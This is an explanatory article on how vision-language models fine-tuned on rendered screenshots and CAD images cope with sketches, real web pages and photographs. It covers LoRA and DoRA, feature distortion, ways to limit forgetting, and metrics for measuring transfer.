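# How fine-tuned vision-language models handle sketches, real designs and photographs that look unlike their training images

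## Fine-tuned vision-language models and their rendered training pictures

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text, including code. For example, a VLM can write the HTML for a web page shown in a picture, or a program that builds a 3D part shown in a picture. Developers who want a VLM for one such task usually start from a pretrained model, called the base model, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of that task.

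Fine-tuning needs images paired with correct answers. Sketches and photographs rarely come with the code that would reproduce them, and paying people to write it is slow. Developers therefore tend to start with code, run it, and save the resulting picture, such as a browser screenshot or a view of a 3D model. The code is then the correct answer for that picture, and a computer can make millions of these pairs.

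Users also supply images unlike the rendered pictures used for training. In *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) list wireframes, hand-drawn sketches and mockups exported from design tools alongside screenshots of running applications. For 3D parts, the training images and users' images hardly overlap. In *CAD-Coder*, Doris, Alam and colleagues (2025) point out that someone with a rendering of a computer-aided design (CAD) model most likely has the model too, and so has little use for a program that recovers it. A more typical user would have a photograph of an object. They say photographs are missing from the training data because pairing them with code at the necessary scale would mean manufacturing hundreds of thousands of physical objects.

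The model trains on one kind of picture and then has to work on another. How much of the training carries over depends partly on how a VLM processes a picture and partly on what the training pictures had in common.

### The three parts and the training loss

A typical VLM has three parts, which *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) describes formally. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of feature vectors. A connector, a small network, maps each vector into the input space of a language model. The language model reads these vectors together with the user's text prompt and writes its answer one token (a word, word fragment or symbol) at a time.

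The language model receives pictures and text in the same form, as vectors. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that Qwen 2.5 VL, a widely used open model, places the image vectors in the context next to the word vectors. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model on which Doris and colleagues based theirs, passes 576 vectors per image through a two-layer connector, according to *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026). The language model has no other access to the picture. A pencil line and a rendered edge can therefore lead to the same code if they produce similar vectors. Otherwise, the language model has to work from an input unlike anything in its fine-tuning.

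Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, written $\theta$, to make the correct code more probable. For an image $X_v$, a prompt $X_q$ and a correct answer made of the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta\left(x_i \mid X_v, X_q, x_{<i}\right)$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for the correct tokens before position $i$. Doris and colleagues write the same objective as a product of probabilities to maximise. Each token contributes a penalty that shrinks as the model's probability for it rises: with natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. Training repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the total over all the pairs.

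The sum in the formula runs only over the training pairs, so it does not directly train the model to handle photographs or sketches unless the training set contains some. The formula also compares code with code, and has no term for how the result looks once the code runs. For example, the scripts that Doris and colleagues trained on draw every rectangle as four separate lines. CadQuery, the Python library they used for the scripts, has a single command that draws the same rectangle. The formula would penalize a model for giving that command a higher probability than the four lines, even though both build the same solid. The tokens $x_{<i}$ are always correct during training, but in use the model continues from its own output, so an early misreading of the picture becomes part of the input for everything after it.

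### All the weights, or a small added set

In full fine-tuning, every weight of the model can change. This is expensive, and every task then needs its own complete copy of the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

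$$W' = W_0 + BA$$

Here $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the base model, and training changes only $A$ and $B$.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 64, the two thin matrices hold $64 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096)$, or about 524,000, which is 3 per cent of that. At rank 8, they hold 0.4 per cent. Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to train GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. After training, one can add $BA$ to $W_0$ and store the sum, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

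A low rank limits the number of independent directions in which a matrix can change, but not how far it can change in each direction. A small added set of trained weights can therefore have a large effect.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DoRA*, looked at how the two methods move the weights. They split each column of a weight matrix into a magnitude (its length) and a direction. Under LoRA, large changes in direction tended to come with large changes in magnitude. Full fine-tuning was more flexible and could change one a lot and the other only a little. Their own method, weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation, gives the magnitudes a trainable vector $m$ of their own and leaves the directions to the LoRA correction:

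$$W' = m \, \frac{W_0 + BA}{\lVert W_0 + BA \rVert_c}$$

The denominator is the length of each column. DoRA needs one more number per column than LoRA. It beat LoRA by 3.7 points on commonsense reasoning with the language model LLaMA-7B, but by only 0.6 points when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the vision-language model LLaVA-7B to follow instructions about images. Both methods are still used. In *Scaling DoRA*, Zelenin and Zhuravlyova (2026) call LoRA the dominant way to fine-tune with few trainable weights, and benchmark faster DoRA code on six VLMs of 8 to 32 billion weights.

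### WebSight and Sightseer

WebSight, a dataset from the AI company Hugging Face, pairs screenshots of web pages with the HTML that produced them. The first version appeared in January 2024 with 823,000 pairs. Hugging Face announced the second, with 2 million pairs, that March in *From screenshots to HTML code* (2024). WebSight is no longer a current resource, but its makers published every step of its construction, including the prompts.

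The web already holds an enormous supply of HTML, and anyone can render it. Laurençon, Tronchon and Sanh (2024), in *Unlocking the conversion of Web Screenshots into HTML Code*, considered this and decided against it. HTML files from the web are full of comments, scripts and data that leave no trace in the screenshot, so a model cannot learn to predict them from the picture. Many files are longer than the maximum input of most models of the time. Many also depend on style sheets and scripts stored elsewhere, which makes it hard to obtain one self-contained file that reproduces the page. Laurençon and colleagues had language models write clean pages instead, in four steps:

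1. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model, wrote several million website concepts. The prompt asked for lists of ten layout ideas for different companies, with variation in colours, positions and line of business. One result was a fashion brand's page with a rotating image carousel and a centred logo.
2. Deepseek-Coder-33b-instruct, a larger model trained mostly on code, turned each concept into a page in HTML and Tailwind CSS. Tailwind is a styling framework whose short class names sit inside the HTML, so the page needs no separate style sheet. The prompt demanded long, real sentences about the business, banned "Lorem ipsum" filler, and allowed images from a single stock-photo service, which returns a picture for any keyword and size.
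3. A filter removed pages with too little text, generic content or images that did not fit the topic.
4. Playwright, a tool that controls a web browser, opened each remaining page and captured its full length as a screenshot.

*Design2Code* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides some independent support for avoiding raw web code. Fine-tuning on scraped pages was extremely unstable and produced lower scores than training on WebSight, though the paper calls this a preliminary experiment and gives no figures. The result probably concerns uncleaned code, because later projects returned to real pages for training data. *WebCode2M* (2024) presents a dataset of 2.56 million pairs from the web and reports that it substantially improves page generation. Other projects kept the real picture and replaced the code. For *Code2World* (2026), GPT-5 rewrote real app screenshots as HTML, and software then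 re-rendered the HTML to check it against the original. Some projects still use wholly generated pairs, including *ScreenCoder* (2025), which adds reinforcement learning after next-token training.

Laurençon and colleagues fine-tuned Sightseer on WebSight. The model has 8 billion weights and combines the language model Mistral-7B with SigLIP-SO400M, a vision encoder pretrained on images and their captions. It accepts images of up to 980 pixels per side and keeps their proportions, which matters for long pages. Before fine-tuning, the base model had trained mostly on web documents that mix text and images, on captioned images, and on datasets for reading printed text.

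Laurençon and colleagues fine-tuned with DoRA at rank 64, because updating all the weights would have required a much lower learning rate to keep training stable. They trained for 1,100 steps of 2,016 examples at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. That makes about 2.2 million examples, which they describe as slightly less than one pass through the data.

They also had trouble deciding when to stop training. The loss on held-out WebSight pages kept falling for several passes through the data, but the longer-trained versions were no better on websites that differed from the training set, so they chose the final version by looking at its output. They based this comparison on inspected samples and reported no score, so the size of the effect is unknown. Still, it is an early sign that improvement on rendered pictures can be a poor guide to improvement on other images. In the same inspection, Sightseer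 converted a hand-drawn page sketch into working HTML but failed on complex layouts.

Si and colleagues trained a second model on the first version of WebSight, using a lighter fine-tuning method. They started with an 18-billion-parameter base model and applied rank-8 LoRA only to its language model. Training ran for 5,000 steps of 32 examples each, or about 160,000 examples, which was a single pass through the one-fifth of the dataset they had sampled.

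### GenCAD-Code

Unlike WebSight, its 3D counterpart, GenCAD-Code, contains parts that people designed. It derives from a collection of a million CAD models that users of the design service Onshape had made public. Other researchers extracted the designs whose construction history uses only flat outlines and extrusions, which push an outline into a solid. In *GenCAD*, Alam and Ahmed (2024) started from 178,238 of these designs and kept the 168,674 that software could build into a solid.

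They then rendered greyscale images of 448 by 448 pixels, with five versions of each part that differ in how far the part is stretched along its three axes. Every image shows the part in isometric view, from a corner direction in which all three axes appear equally foreshortened and parallel edges stay parallel. A photograph taken close to an object looks different because parallel edges converge.

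Doris and colleagues supplied the code by using a script to translate Alam and Ahmed's data into CadQuery. In that data, each part is a list of commands (line, arc, circle or extrude) with numerical parameters. The script produced 163,671 CAD programs, 147,289 of them for training. The programs average 611 tokens. Most are short and describe simple parts, an imbalance that Doris and colleagues say they want to correct.

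CAD-Coder was trained on only the unstretched picture of each part, with one fixed prompt that asked for the CadQuery code and nothing else. The model connects the language model Vicuna-13B to a CLIP vision encoder, which, like SigLIP, was trained on images and their captions. The first of two training stages trained only the connector to link image vectors to words, using 595,000 general captioned images. The second stage used the CAD pairs and updated the connector and all the language model's weights, while the vision encoder stayed frozen. This stage was one pass in batches of 128, or about 1,150 steps. Sightseer's step count was similar, but CAD-Coder processed far fewer examples and updated far more weights.

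### What never varies

Both datasets vary in the ways their makers cared about. WebSight's pages differ in topic, layout, palette and length, and GenCAD-Code has well over a hundred thousand different parts. But every pair was made with a renderer and a fixed set of instructions, which leave some properties constant.

| Property | WebSight (second version) | GenCAD-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | Straight-on capture of the whole page | Isometric view |
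| Colour | Varies, but always as the browser paints it, with no lighting or paper tone | Grey |
| Line quality | Exact, even edges | Exact, even edges |
| Text style | Digital fonts; full sentences about a business | No labels or dimensions in the picture |
| Code style | One HTML file with Tailwind classes | CadQuery from one conversion script; lines, arcs, circles and extrusions only |

If a property is the same in every training picture, training does not teach the model how to respond when it changes. The fine-tuned model may ignore the change, perhaps because its vision encoder was trained earlier on ordinary photographs. It may equally have come to depend on the property staying the same. For example, grey shading in an exact isometric view is a reliable cue to the angle of a surface, and nothing in GenCAD-Code penalises a model for relying on it. The training loss cannot distinguish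 a model that relies on such a cue from one that does not, because both give the same answers on rendered pictures.

The features that stay constant in the training images therefore determine what will look unfamiliar to a model, and they differ between the two datasets. A colour photograph differs from the GenCAD-Code images in both colour and viewpoint. A model trained on WebSight has seen colourful web pages but not handwriting. The last row of the table concerns the output. A user who wants conventional style sheets, or a part with rounded edges, is asking for code that the fine-tuning pairs never contained.

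### Appearance shift and content shift

A test image made by the same process as the fine-tuning images is a familiar input. Other inputs can differ from the training pictures in two distinct ways.

In an appearance shift, the input looks different while the correct answer stays the same. An image changed in this way is an unfamiliar-looking input. For example, besides their grey renderings, Alam and Ahmed made a second set of pictures by running an edge detector over each image and slightly blurring the result, which leaves something like a line drawing. The shading is gone, but the part and the program that builds it are unchanged. These drawings are still software output, without the wobble or missing strokes of a pencil sketch, so the shift is mild.

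In a content shift, the input contains something different, and the correct answer changes with it. Real web pages are the standard case. Vu, Hy and Hoang (2025), in *Multimodal graph representation learning for website generation based on visual sketch*, compared WebSight with the 484 real pages that Si and colleagues had collected as a test set:

| Average per page | WebSight (second version) | Real pages |
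|---|---|---|
| Length of the code in tokens | 708 | 31,216 |
| HTML tags | 19 | 158 |
| Depth of nesting | 6 | 13 |

The real files are 44 times as long as the training files. Some of the extra length probably comes from the style rules that Si and colleagues copied into each file, many of which may have little visible effect. The real files also have about eight times as many tags, which is a better guide to how much more is on the page. Either way, a model that learned to write a few hundred tokens has to produce a far longer answer, even if every font and colour matched its training pictures.

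Real inputs usually differ from the training images in both appearance and content, in different proportions. A photograph of a metal bracket has colour, perspective, shadows and a background, and the bracket may well have rounded edges, which no program in GenCAD-Code can describe. A screenshot of a real page comes from a browser, as WebSight's pictures do, so what is new is mostly content, along with some unfamiliar design conventions. A pencil sketch of a page tends to look drastically different from a training page and often has less content.

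This makes a low score on real inputs hard to interpret by itself. The model may have misread the picture, or it may have read the picture correctly but been unable to write a program of the required length or kind. Separating these explanations requires a test that changes either the pictures or the required programs and keeps the other fixed. Doris and colleagues did this on a very small scale by 3D-printing five parts from their own test set and photographing them.

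## What fine-tuning keeps and what it overwrites

The base model learned to interpret images and write code by training on data far broader than any set of renderings. Fine-tuning on renderings can weaken either ability, and the damage can occur in different parts of the model.

### A sketch's path through the model

Suppose a user sketches a web page in pencil, with a box for the header, a crossed rectangle for an image and squiggles for text. The vision encoder divides the picture into patches and computes a feature vector for each. CLIP, the encoder in CAD-Coder, learned its features from 400 million captioned images from the web. As Li, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generalizing Vision-Language Models to Novel Domains*, CLIP's training moved each image's vector closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. People caption drawings as well as photographs,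 and a drawing of a house gets many of the same words as a photograph of one. The two pictures probably end up with similar features, which is the main reason to expect a model trained on renderings to cope with a sketch at all. If fine-tuning then updates the encoder on screenshots alone, the loss favours features that work for screenshots and does nothing to maintain that similarity.

The connector does a simpler job. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) trains connectors while the rest of the model stays frozen. These connectors map each patch separately, so they cannot use neighbouring patches to interpret an unclear one. After CAD-Coder is fine-tuned on grey CAD renderings, its connector may not give a sensible translation for vectors unlike those the renderings produce.

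The language model has to combine the patches, recognise that four uneven strokes form a rectangle, and write code for it. Pretraining supplies its knowledge of HTML or Python, what a crossed rectangle usually means in a page sketch, and how to follow instructions. Fine-tuning makes many of its changes in the language model. Doris and colleagues updated all of the language model's weights, and Si and colleagues trained no other part of the system. Because the training answers all share one style, fine-tuning can make that style more probable for any input, including inputs that call for a different one.

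### Feature distortion

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) is an influential account of how fine-tuning can damage visual features, and it predates most of today's VLMs. The researchers studied image classifiers made of a pretrained feature extractor and a new output layer, called the head. They compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the features and trains only the head.

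Their theory uses a linear model, in which an input $x$ has the features $Bx$ and the head $v$ turns these into the answer $v^\top Bx$. With squared error on a training pair $(x, y)$, the gradient for the features is

$$\nabla_B = 2\,(v^\top Bx - y)\, v\, x^\top$$

Every update is a multiple of $x^\top$, so training changes features along the directions present in the training data but not in directions perpendicular to all the training inputs. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. It causes errors because the head adjusts to the changed features but is then also applied to the unchanged ones.

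A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. Let $x_1$ measure how strongly a picture shows a box in clean rendered edges, and $x_2$ how strongly it shows one in pencil. Both should count equally, so the correct answer is $15x_1 + 15x_2$. Pretraining has produced a single good feature, $4x_1 + 4x_2$, which also weights them equally. The head multiplies this feature by a number $v$, which starts at 0. The only training input is a rendering, $(1, 0)$, whose correct answer is 15.

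Linear probing keeps the feature and raises $v$ to 3.75, which gives $4 \times 3.75 = 15$. A sketch, $(0, 1)$, then also gets 15, although the training data included no sketches.

Full fine-tuning changes both $v$ and $b_1$, the feature's weight on $x_1$. The weight on $x_2$ stays at 4 because $x_2$ is zero in the training data. If the steps are very small, $b_1^2 - v^2$ keeps its starting value of 16. Training stops when $b_1 v = 15$, and the only positive solution to both equations is $b_1 = 5$ and $v = 3$. The rendering then gets $5 \times 3 = 15$, but the sketch gets $4 \times 3 = 12$.

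| | Weight on rendered edges | Weight on pencil | Head | Answer for the rendering | Answer for the sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear probing | 4 | 4 | 3.75 | 15 | 15 |
| Full fine-tuning | 5 | 4 | 3 | 15 | 12 |

Both methods fit the training data perfectly, so the training loss doesn't reveal the problem. The pencil weight also stays the same. The model gets the sketch wrong because its head is now fitted to a feature that responds more strongly to renderings.

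Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for linear models. If the pretrained features are good and the head starts far from the right value, the error outside the training directions stays above a positive bound throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early does not avoid the problem. In the example, the sketch's answer rises from 0 to 12 and never reaches 15.

Their experiments on real networks mostly agree. Over ten pairs of familiar and unfamiliar test sets, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1 per cent accuracy on familiar images and 59.3 per cent on unfamiliar ones, while linear probing averaged 82.9 and 66.2 per cent. In one experiment, networks trained on sketches had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings of the same categories. Linear probing reached 79.7 per cent and full fine-tuning only 55.5. This is the reverse of a user bringing a sketch to a model trained on renderings.

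Fine-tuning did better when the unfamiliar images closely resembled the training images and when the pretrained features were worse. The split between moved and unmoved features was also far less clean than in the theory. On a dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. Real images share many directions, so updates for one kind of image carry over to others. The theory explains why a loss can occur better than it predicts how large the loss will be.

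It also applies less directly to a VLM. The proof depends on a head that starts at zero or at random, whereas a VLM produces its output with a language model that can already write code. In the example, if $v$ starts at 3 instead of 0, the sketch's answer ends at about 13.8, so the error shrinks from 3 to 1.2. In a LLaVA-style model, the connector does start from scratch. CAD-Coder trains the connector separately first, which should limit this kind of distortion during later fine-tuning.

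### Four ways to limit the damage

The simplest remedy is to freeze the vision encoder, as CAD-Coder does. The encoder then produces the same features for a sketch after fine-tuning as before. But training cannot add information the features lack, such as precise proportions. A large gap between renderings and photographs can also remain, even with a frozen encoder as strong as DINOv3.

A second option is to train the head first and then the whole network. When the features are unfrozen, the head already gives nearly the right answers, so the gradients are small. In the example, full fine-tuning from $v = 3.75$ would change nothing. This two-step method was the best on average in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, with 85.7 per cent accuracy on familiar images and 68.9 per cent on unfamiliar ones. In the animal dataset, it moved the features less than a tenth as far as ordinary fine-tuning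 did.

Developers can also let everything train but add a penalty for drifting from the pretrained model. One version, L2-SP, penalises changes in the $N$ weights, and another, based on a method called LDIFS, penalises changes in the features $f(x)$ of a batch of $M$ images:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\theta_{\text{new}}^{(i)} - \theta_{\text{old}}^{(i)}\right)^2 \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left\lVert f_{\text{new}}(x_j) - f_{\text{old}}(x_j)\right\rVert^2$$

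A multiplier in the loss sets the strength of each penalty. A small change in the weights can produce a large change in the features, so the two penalties can have quite different effects.

The fourth remedy comes after training. Weight averaging, in a version known as WiSE-FT, mixes the old and new weights:

$$\theta = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

A weighted average of the base and fine-tuned weights, with weight $\alpha$ on the fine-tuned ones, gives the base model at $\alpha = 0$ and the fine-tuned model at $\alpha = 1$. Values in between give up some of the new skill to keep more of the old abilities. For a model tuned with LoRA, the averaged weights are $W_0 + \alpha BA$, so a developer can try different mixtures by rescaling the learned correction $BA$, without further training. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?* (2025), Zhu,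 Gong and colleagues found that averaging protected a VLM's general abilities well, but that the best $\alpha$ had to be chosen separately for each task.

In *Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models*, Ypsilantis, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the penalties and averaging on a SigLIP encoder, a smaller relative of the one in Sightseer. They fine-tuned the smaller encoder to find photographs of the same product in an online shop's catalogue, then tested it on new products, other image collections (cars, clothes, food, plants and animals, and general photographs), and matching photographs with captions. Higher scores are better.

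| Method | New products | Other image collections | Matching images and captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.9 | 50.9 | 68.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.9 | 44.9 | 55.7 |
| Weight penalty | 74.7 | 47.9 | 60.8 |
| Feature penalty on product photographs | 69.5 | 49.5 | 65.7 |
| Feature penalty on general photographs | 75.9 | 50.7 | 66.6 |
| Averaging, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 65.4 | 50.8 | 66.8 |
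| Weight penalty plus feature penalty on general photographs | 75.8 | 50.8 | 67.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the encoder's scores by 6 points on other images and almost 13 on captions, although the training contained no captions. The drop on captions matters for VLMs because the connector and the language model rely on the link between image features and words. Averaging prevented nearly all of the damage but lost more than a third of the gain on products. The feature penalty on general photographs kept nearly all of the gain, and adding the weight penalty improved the results only slightly.

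The choice of images for the feature penalty made a large difference. When Ypsilantis and colleagues applied the penalty to the product photographs, it held back the features that the task needed to change and protected other images less well. By analogy, a developer who fine-tunes an encoder on screenshots should probably apply the penalty to varied photographs and drawings. Their comparison does not test this directly, because it includes no sketches and no language model writing code. It also leaves out freezing the encoder and training the head first.

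### CLIP on photographs and drawings

Image classification is a cleaner test of appearance shift. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings of the same categories.

CLIP can classify these images without any fine-tuning. For each category, its text encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of a violin" into a vector, and CLIP picks the category whose vector is closest in direction to the image's vector. Prompt tuning improves on this with a few labelled photographs per category. It replaces the words around the category name with trainable vectors:

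$$t_c = [U]_0 \dots [U]_k\,[\text{category } c]\,[U]_{k+1} \dots [U]_m$$

CoOp, the original method of this kind, trains only the vectors $[U]$ and leaves both encoders frozen, so the image features of photographs and drawings do not change. MaPLe, a later method, also inserts trainable vectors inside both encoders, which lets it change how CLIP processes an image.

*Multi-Cache Enhanced Prototype Learning for Test-Time Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for a CLIP model the same size as the one Kumar and colleagues used in their ImageNet experiments. The last column divides the change on drawings by the change on photographs to show how much of the gain on photographs carries over to drawings.

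| Method | Source | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | Chen and colleagues | 66.7 | 46.1 | |
| CoOp | Chen and colleagues | 71.5 | 48.0 | 40% |
| MaPLe | Chen and colleagues | 70.7 | 49.2 | 77% |
| Linear probing | Kumar and colleagues | 79.7 | 46.4 | 2% |
| Full fine-tuning | Kumar and colleagues | 81.7 | 40.5 | Negative |

The sizes of the gains are not comparable between the two sources, but the pattern is still informative. Kumar and colleagues trained on over a million photographs, while the prompt methods normally use a small sample. Full fine-tuning raised accuracy on photographs by 15 points and lowered it on drawings by almost 6. With CoOp, accuracy on drawings rose two-fifths as much as accuracy on photographs, and with MaPLe it rose about three-quarters as much. But MaPLe scored only 1.2 points higher than CoOp on drawings,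 so this single benchmark is weak evidence that its design is better.

Linear probing gained 13 points on photographs and almost nothing on drawings. Its features were frozen, so it cannot have damaged how CLIP represents a drawing, but its new head was fitted to the features of photographs. Freezing the encoder can therefore prevent a loss on sketches without extending the gain on photographs to them.

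### Which parts of a VLM to train

Zhu and colleagues tested the parts of a full VLM separately by training only some of the weights of LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, in each run. They taught it five skills in turn: identifying birds, counting objects, answering questions about medical images, reading text in photographs and telling the time from clocks. They measured the average gain on each new skill and the change on eight general benchmarks at the end of the sequence.

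| Part trained | Gain on the new skills (points) | Change on general benchmarks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | +9.6 | −10.8 |
| Connector | +2.3 | −1.3 |
| Whole language model | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Only the attention weights of the language model | +24.9 | −0.6 |
| Everything | +29.9 | −27.4 |

For this model, training the vision encoder brought a modest gain and a larger loss. Most of the learning happened in the language model, and most of the forgetting could happen there too. The result depended heavily on which of its weights changed. Attention layers move information between positions, for example from an image patch to the word the model is about to write. Feed-forward layers, which make up much of the rest, strongly influence which token comes next. Training only the attention weights kept over three-quarters of the gain and almost all of the general ability.

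The results of training the vision encoder vary between models. With Qwen2.5-VL, training the encoder and connector together produced a gain of 12.1 points and a loss of 6.2, while training the language model produced a gain of 16.8 and a loss of 24.6. Training the attention weights again worked well, with a gain of 16.1 points and no loss.

Much of the apparent forgetting was a bias in the output. After training on counting, the model became more likely to write numbers when asked for an ordinary caption, and one caption read "There are 2 photos in the photo". The model still recognised the objects. Across methods and training steps, a stronger bias was closely associated with a larger drop on the general benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.84). Some of the lost performance came back when Zhu and colleagues trained the model on a different skill, which suggests that the knowledge was still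 there. They also cite evidence that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on fixed answers, because it changes the output less.

The general benchmarks use different questions from the training tasks, so their results are weak evidence of how a model answers a familiar question about an unfamiliar-looking picture. Evidence from robotics is closer to that case. In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenVLA, a VLM that other researchers had trained further to output robot movements, on 1,400 demonstrations in a simulator. They then tested it with changed textures, backgrounds and objects.

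To measure visual damage, they froze the model and trained a simple classifier on its internal features to recognise ordinary photographs. Accuracy fell from 79.9 per cent before this fine-tuning to 77.5 per cent after it. OpenVLA showed much larger losses in recognition when compared with the VLM it came from. It picked out a named weather symbol 32 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for the original VLM. For traffic signs, the figures were 29 and 48 per cent. Recognition of colours was unchanged, which Kachaev and colleagues attribute to colour being useful in the robot data. The same reasoning suggests that a model fine-tuned on grey CAD renderings could keep its sense of shape but lose some of its ability to deal with colour, though nobody seems to have measured this.

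Kachaev and colleagues also used a feature penalty, which kept the model's features close to those of a separate, frozen vision encoder. Applying it to the middle layers of the language model raised the average success rate under visual changes from 66 to 72 per cent, while applying it to OpenVLA's own vision encoder left the average at 66 per cent. They conclude that most of the damage occurs after the encoder, where the model combines image and text. This evidence is indirect, since the best place for a repair need not be where the damage is, but it is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' view that the language model needs at least as much attention as the encoder.

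With its encoder frozen, OpenVLA had success rates of 5 per cent or less in every test. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that the fixed features no longer matched the rest of the model as it changed. This does not happen with every model, since CAD-Coder works with a frozen encoder. Robot control may need details of position that the frozen features did not supply well enough.

In some cases the vision encoder is the right part to train. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) trains CLIP to resist adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool a model. It trains only the vision encoder on these images, because training the text encoder as well made the results significantly worse. The training set therefore contained the kind of image the encoder had to handle, whereas fine-tuning only on renderings, such as clean screenshots, does not expose the encoder to pencil lines.

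### The fillet test

Doris and colleagues ran a small experiment that tests CAD-Coder's code writing separately from its image reading. CAD-Coder first wrote a program for a plain rectangular block from a picture. They then asked it in text to add fillets, or rounded edges, so misreading an unfamiliar image could not explain a failure. CadQuery has a command for fillets, but none of the fine-tuning programs uses it.

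Even with the correct syntax in the prompt, CAD-Coder failed to add the fillet. It wrote a longer version of its first program, without the fillet command and with errors that stopped it from running. Doris and colleagues also asked the original Vicuna, the language model inside CAD-Coder, for a box with filleted edges. Without any CAD fine-tuning, Vicuna could not write valid code for that either. It therefore lacked the knowledge before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning did not destroy it.

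They then tried Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, a language model trained for programming, which wrote a correct filleted box when asked in text. They built a new version of CAD-Coder around it with the same training procedure. After fine-tuning, it also failed the fillet test because it misused the command that selects the edges. They repeated the training with half the learning rate, so that each step changed the weights less, and this version added the fillets correctly.

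| Language model | Learning rate | Fillet test | Average IoU on familiar inputs | Programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | Failed | 0.675 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | Failed | 0.641 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | Passed | 0.592 | 94% |

IoU (intersection over union) is the volume shared by the generated part and the correct one, divided by the total volume they cover together. A perfect match scores 1. With the lower learning rate, the model kept more of its earlier knowledge but learned the new task less well, and its IoU was 0.049 lower.

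The successful version still needed a prompt that spelled out the fillet command, and it failed when the prompt only asked for fillets on all edges. The model seems to have kept the knowledge but needed a strong hint to use it, which would fit the output bias that Zhu and colleagues found. The form of the request may also have contributed. The fixed prompt used in fine-tuning asked for a complete program, so a follow-up request to edit a part was new to the model. Doris and colleagues report the test for only one simple block, so it shows that fine-tuning can suppress a command the language model knew, but not how often this happens.

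## How transfer to unfamiliar-looking inputs is measured

A test of transfer changes only the picture and keeps the correct code the same, so any drop in score must be caused by the change in picture. The fillet test, by contrast, required new code but didn't use an unfamiliar picture.

### The same object in several appearances

*STARFLOW* (Bechard, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset that comes close to this design. It contains workflows, automated business processes in which a trigger, such as an incoming email, starts a series of actions, conditions and loops. Software generated each workflow as structured text and drew it as a diagram. Hired annotators redrew many of the diagrams on paper, on a whiteboard or in a drawing program, and screenshots came from a commercial workflow editor. One workflow can therefore appear in up to five forms, all with the same correct answer.

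The researchers split the data by workflow, so no workflow in the test set appears in the training set in any form. If they had split it by picture, a model could recognise a workflow from a few words on the whiteboard and repeat the answer it had learned from the diagram, without reading the rest. In *RealCAD*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) took the same precaution with photographs of 3D-printed parts by removing all renderings of the test parts from the training data.

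*Sketch2Code* (Li, Zhang and Yang, 2024) uses 731 commissioned sketches of the 484 real web pages in Si and colleagues' test set, so every sketch has a matching screenshot. About a third of the pages were sketched by two or more people, which helps separate the effect of sketching from the effect of one person's drawing style.

Matched pictures measure transfer only if fine-tuning leaves out some of the appearances. Bechard and colleagues trained on all five, so even their whiteboard drawings resemble training images. They also tested one new appearance, using 60 screenshots from an older workflow platform. But these screenshots show different workflows, and some of the steps have no direct equivalent in the target format, so both appearance and content changed.

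An input that looks unlike the fine-tuning images may still be familiar to the base model. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *OODBench* that most leading VLMs are closed or release only their weights, so outsiders cannot inspect the original training data. A base model may have seen many sketches, and testing it on sketches is the only practical way to find out how well it could already handle them.

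### Transfer gap, gain retained and effective robustness

Let $S$ be a model's average score, with $F$ for familiar inputs and $U$ for matched unfamiliar-looking ones. The transfer gap is

$$\text{transfer gap} = S^{F}_{\text{tuned}} - S^{U}_{\text{tuned}}$$

and the gain retained is

$$\text{gain retained} = \frac{S^{U}_{\text{tuned}} - S^{U}_{\text{base}}}{S^{F}_{\text{tuned}} - S^{F}_{\text{base}}}$$

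A value of 1 means the whole improvement carries over to the unfamiliar inputs, 0 means none of it does, and a negative value means fine-tuning made the model worse on them.

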